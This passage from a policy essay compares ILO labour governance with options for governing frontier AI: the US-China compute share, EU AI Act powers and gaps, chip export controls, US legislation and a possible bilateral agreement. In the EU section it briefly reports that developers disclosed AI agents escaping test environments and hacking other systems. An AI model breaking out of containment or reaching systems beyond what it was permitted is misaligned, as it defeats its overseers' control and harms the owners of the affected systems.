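Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN panel's first report, write that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. An agreement on developing AI that lacks both countries would therefore cover only about a tenth of that computing power. Their combined share of about 90 per cent is twice the 45 per cent that was enough to keep others out in the invented labour standard example.

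Computing power is only a rough measure of who can build a leading model, since a French company can rent American machines. But model counts show the same pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

Harm from AI can also cross borders more easily than harm in labour law. If the United States does not ratify a convention on working hours, American workers go without its protection, but Norwegian workers can still have it. With AI, someone could use an American model to attack a Norwegian hospital's computers, and testing rules for Norwegian developers would not protect the hospital.

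When AI improves quickly, a country that holds back its developers while others do not falls further behind. The UN panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. A government that delays its developers by six months could therefore put them about one doubling behind. The ILO normally takes two years to negotiate a convention, enough time for three to six doublings at that rate.

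The EU may be responding to this pressure. At the Paris summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would cut bureaucratic hurdles because Europe risked falling behind the United States and China. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. At the UN dialogue in July it warned other countries against a race to the bottom. Competition may not fully explain the delay, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late. European standards bodies approved the first only that summer.

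The concentration of frontier AI development makes the race easier to limit in one respect. The United States and China could cover most of that development between them if they wanted to, whereas the ILO had to persuade dozens of governments to adopt each standard.

### What the European Union can reach

The EU can regulate American companies that sell in Europe, even without American consent. When it ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies through the AI Act. The Act covers any company that puts AI systems on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

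Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. A developer that expects a large reward for reaching the next model first might pay the fine, but losing access to the market would hurt it more. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

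The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The cases could show how much the AI Act doesn't cover. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers such tests. The act's preamble also leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product it offers to others or affect people's rights. If a company in San Francisco trained a powerful model, used it for six months to design the next one and never sold it, the EU would have little to inspect or ban, even though that model might speed up the race more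 than any product on sale in Paris.

European dependence on foreign models is another limit. When the United States bans cotton from Xinjiang, shirt makers can buy cotton elsewhere, but a European company that loses access to a leading model has few alternatives of the same quality. Washington can also cut off supply itself. Participants at the Brookings forum said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, and the Commission cannot recall copies that people already have. These developers may also have little European revenue for the Commission to fine.

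These limits matter less for rules about how companies use AI inside Europe. The EU can require a bank in Madrid to tell its customers that they are talking to a machine, wherever the software came from. C193, the ILO's platform-work convention, relies on the same kind of local control.

### Chips and domestic law

A few countries control the machines and factories that produce advanced AI chips, and most of these countries are American partners. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing equipment, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

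Restrictions on chip exports, unlike conditions on market access, can affect models that are never sold, because developers need chips to build those too. They can slow Chinese training without China's agreement. But they do nothing to restrain the American companies that hold most of the computing power, and they can't affect models that China has already trained. They may also convince China that talk of safety is a cover for keeping it behind. The American government is currently more concerned with selling chips to friendly countries than with using them to enforce safety rules. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that President Trump had repealed the previous administration's export framework, which put countries such as India in a second tier.

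The American government could regulate frontier developers most directly through its own law, but so far it has mostly asked for cooperation. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It does not directly mention testing, so officials may get early access without clear instructions on what to look for. California goes further by requiring developers to report certain safety incidents.

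Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for federal AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluations would cover models that companies use internally, which are the main gap in European law. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

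American law cannot regulate developers in China, so a senator who objects to slowing American companies can always ask what China will do. Policymakers in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. Speakers at the Brookings forum said that Chinese law already contains some of the risk categories used in international safety reports. They disagreed about whether recent American AI releases had begun to change how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks.

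### A direct agreement

The United States and China have reached one limited understanding about AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is not a treaty, has no inspection system and does not limit the development of any model. Both governments probably intended to keep humans in control anyway, so it resembles the American ratifications of ILO conventions that matched existing law. It may still be useful as a promise not to give up that control later.

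An agreement between the United States and China to slow frontier AI development or test frontier models would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It could in principle apply to models kept inside companies as well as those on sale. Both countries would have to give something up, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Neither country currently seems likely to let the other's inspectors in to check.

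Participants at the Brookings forum suggested starting with narrower subjects, such as how to respond to incidents involving downloadable models or how to report risks to the financial system. They doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI without this kind of cooperation between the United States and China. An agreement between only those two countries would still not cover developers elsewhere or models that anyone can already download. The other 191 UN members would also have no say in its terms, though they would share the risks if the terms were too weak.

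### The ILO as a model for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI organisation based partly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The organisation would certify countries whose regulation met its standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The ILO has no such sanction against outsiders, and members that restrict trade over labour standards act on their own.

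This design handles the participation problem better than the ILO's, as long as the outsiders are small. If the United States and China both stayed out, members would have to refuse goods made with most of the world's leading AI. They would also struggle to organise chip controls without American help. The plan therefore needs at least one of the two to join, preferably the United States.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes. It suggests that a single AI body might be more efficient and politically powerful than many separate ones, but might also be slow and find it hard to combine strict rules with wide participation. The summit texts support the point about participation, since the New Delhi declaration attracted both the United States and China by requiring almost nothing of them.

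Separating membership from ratification, as the ILO does, could partly solve this problem. An AI organisation with the same structure could write strict conventions for willing countries while the United States and China remained members, still open to questions and complaints. This is the best argument for copying the ILO. But a leading power might go decades without ratifying, as the United States has with C87, the convention on union rights. The current American administration might not accept even this arrangement, since it voted against a panel that only summarises research.

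Giving votes in such a body to groups other than governments, as the ILO does, could also produce stricter conventions than governments would write alone, though these might be harder to ratify. Organisers of the UN dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

AI companies already have a place in some of these institutions. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026, brings executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic together with heads of state and UN officials. An ILO for AI would also need delegates for the people who bear the risks. At the ILO, trade unions provide those delegates, but no comparable organisation represents the people a frontier model might harm.
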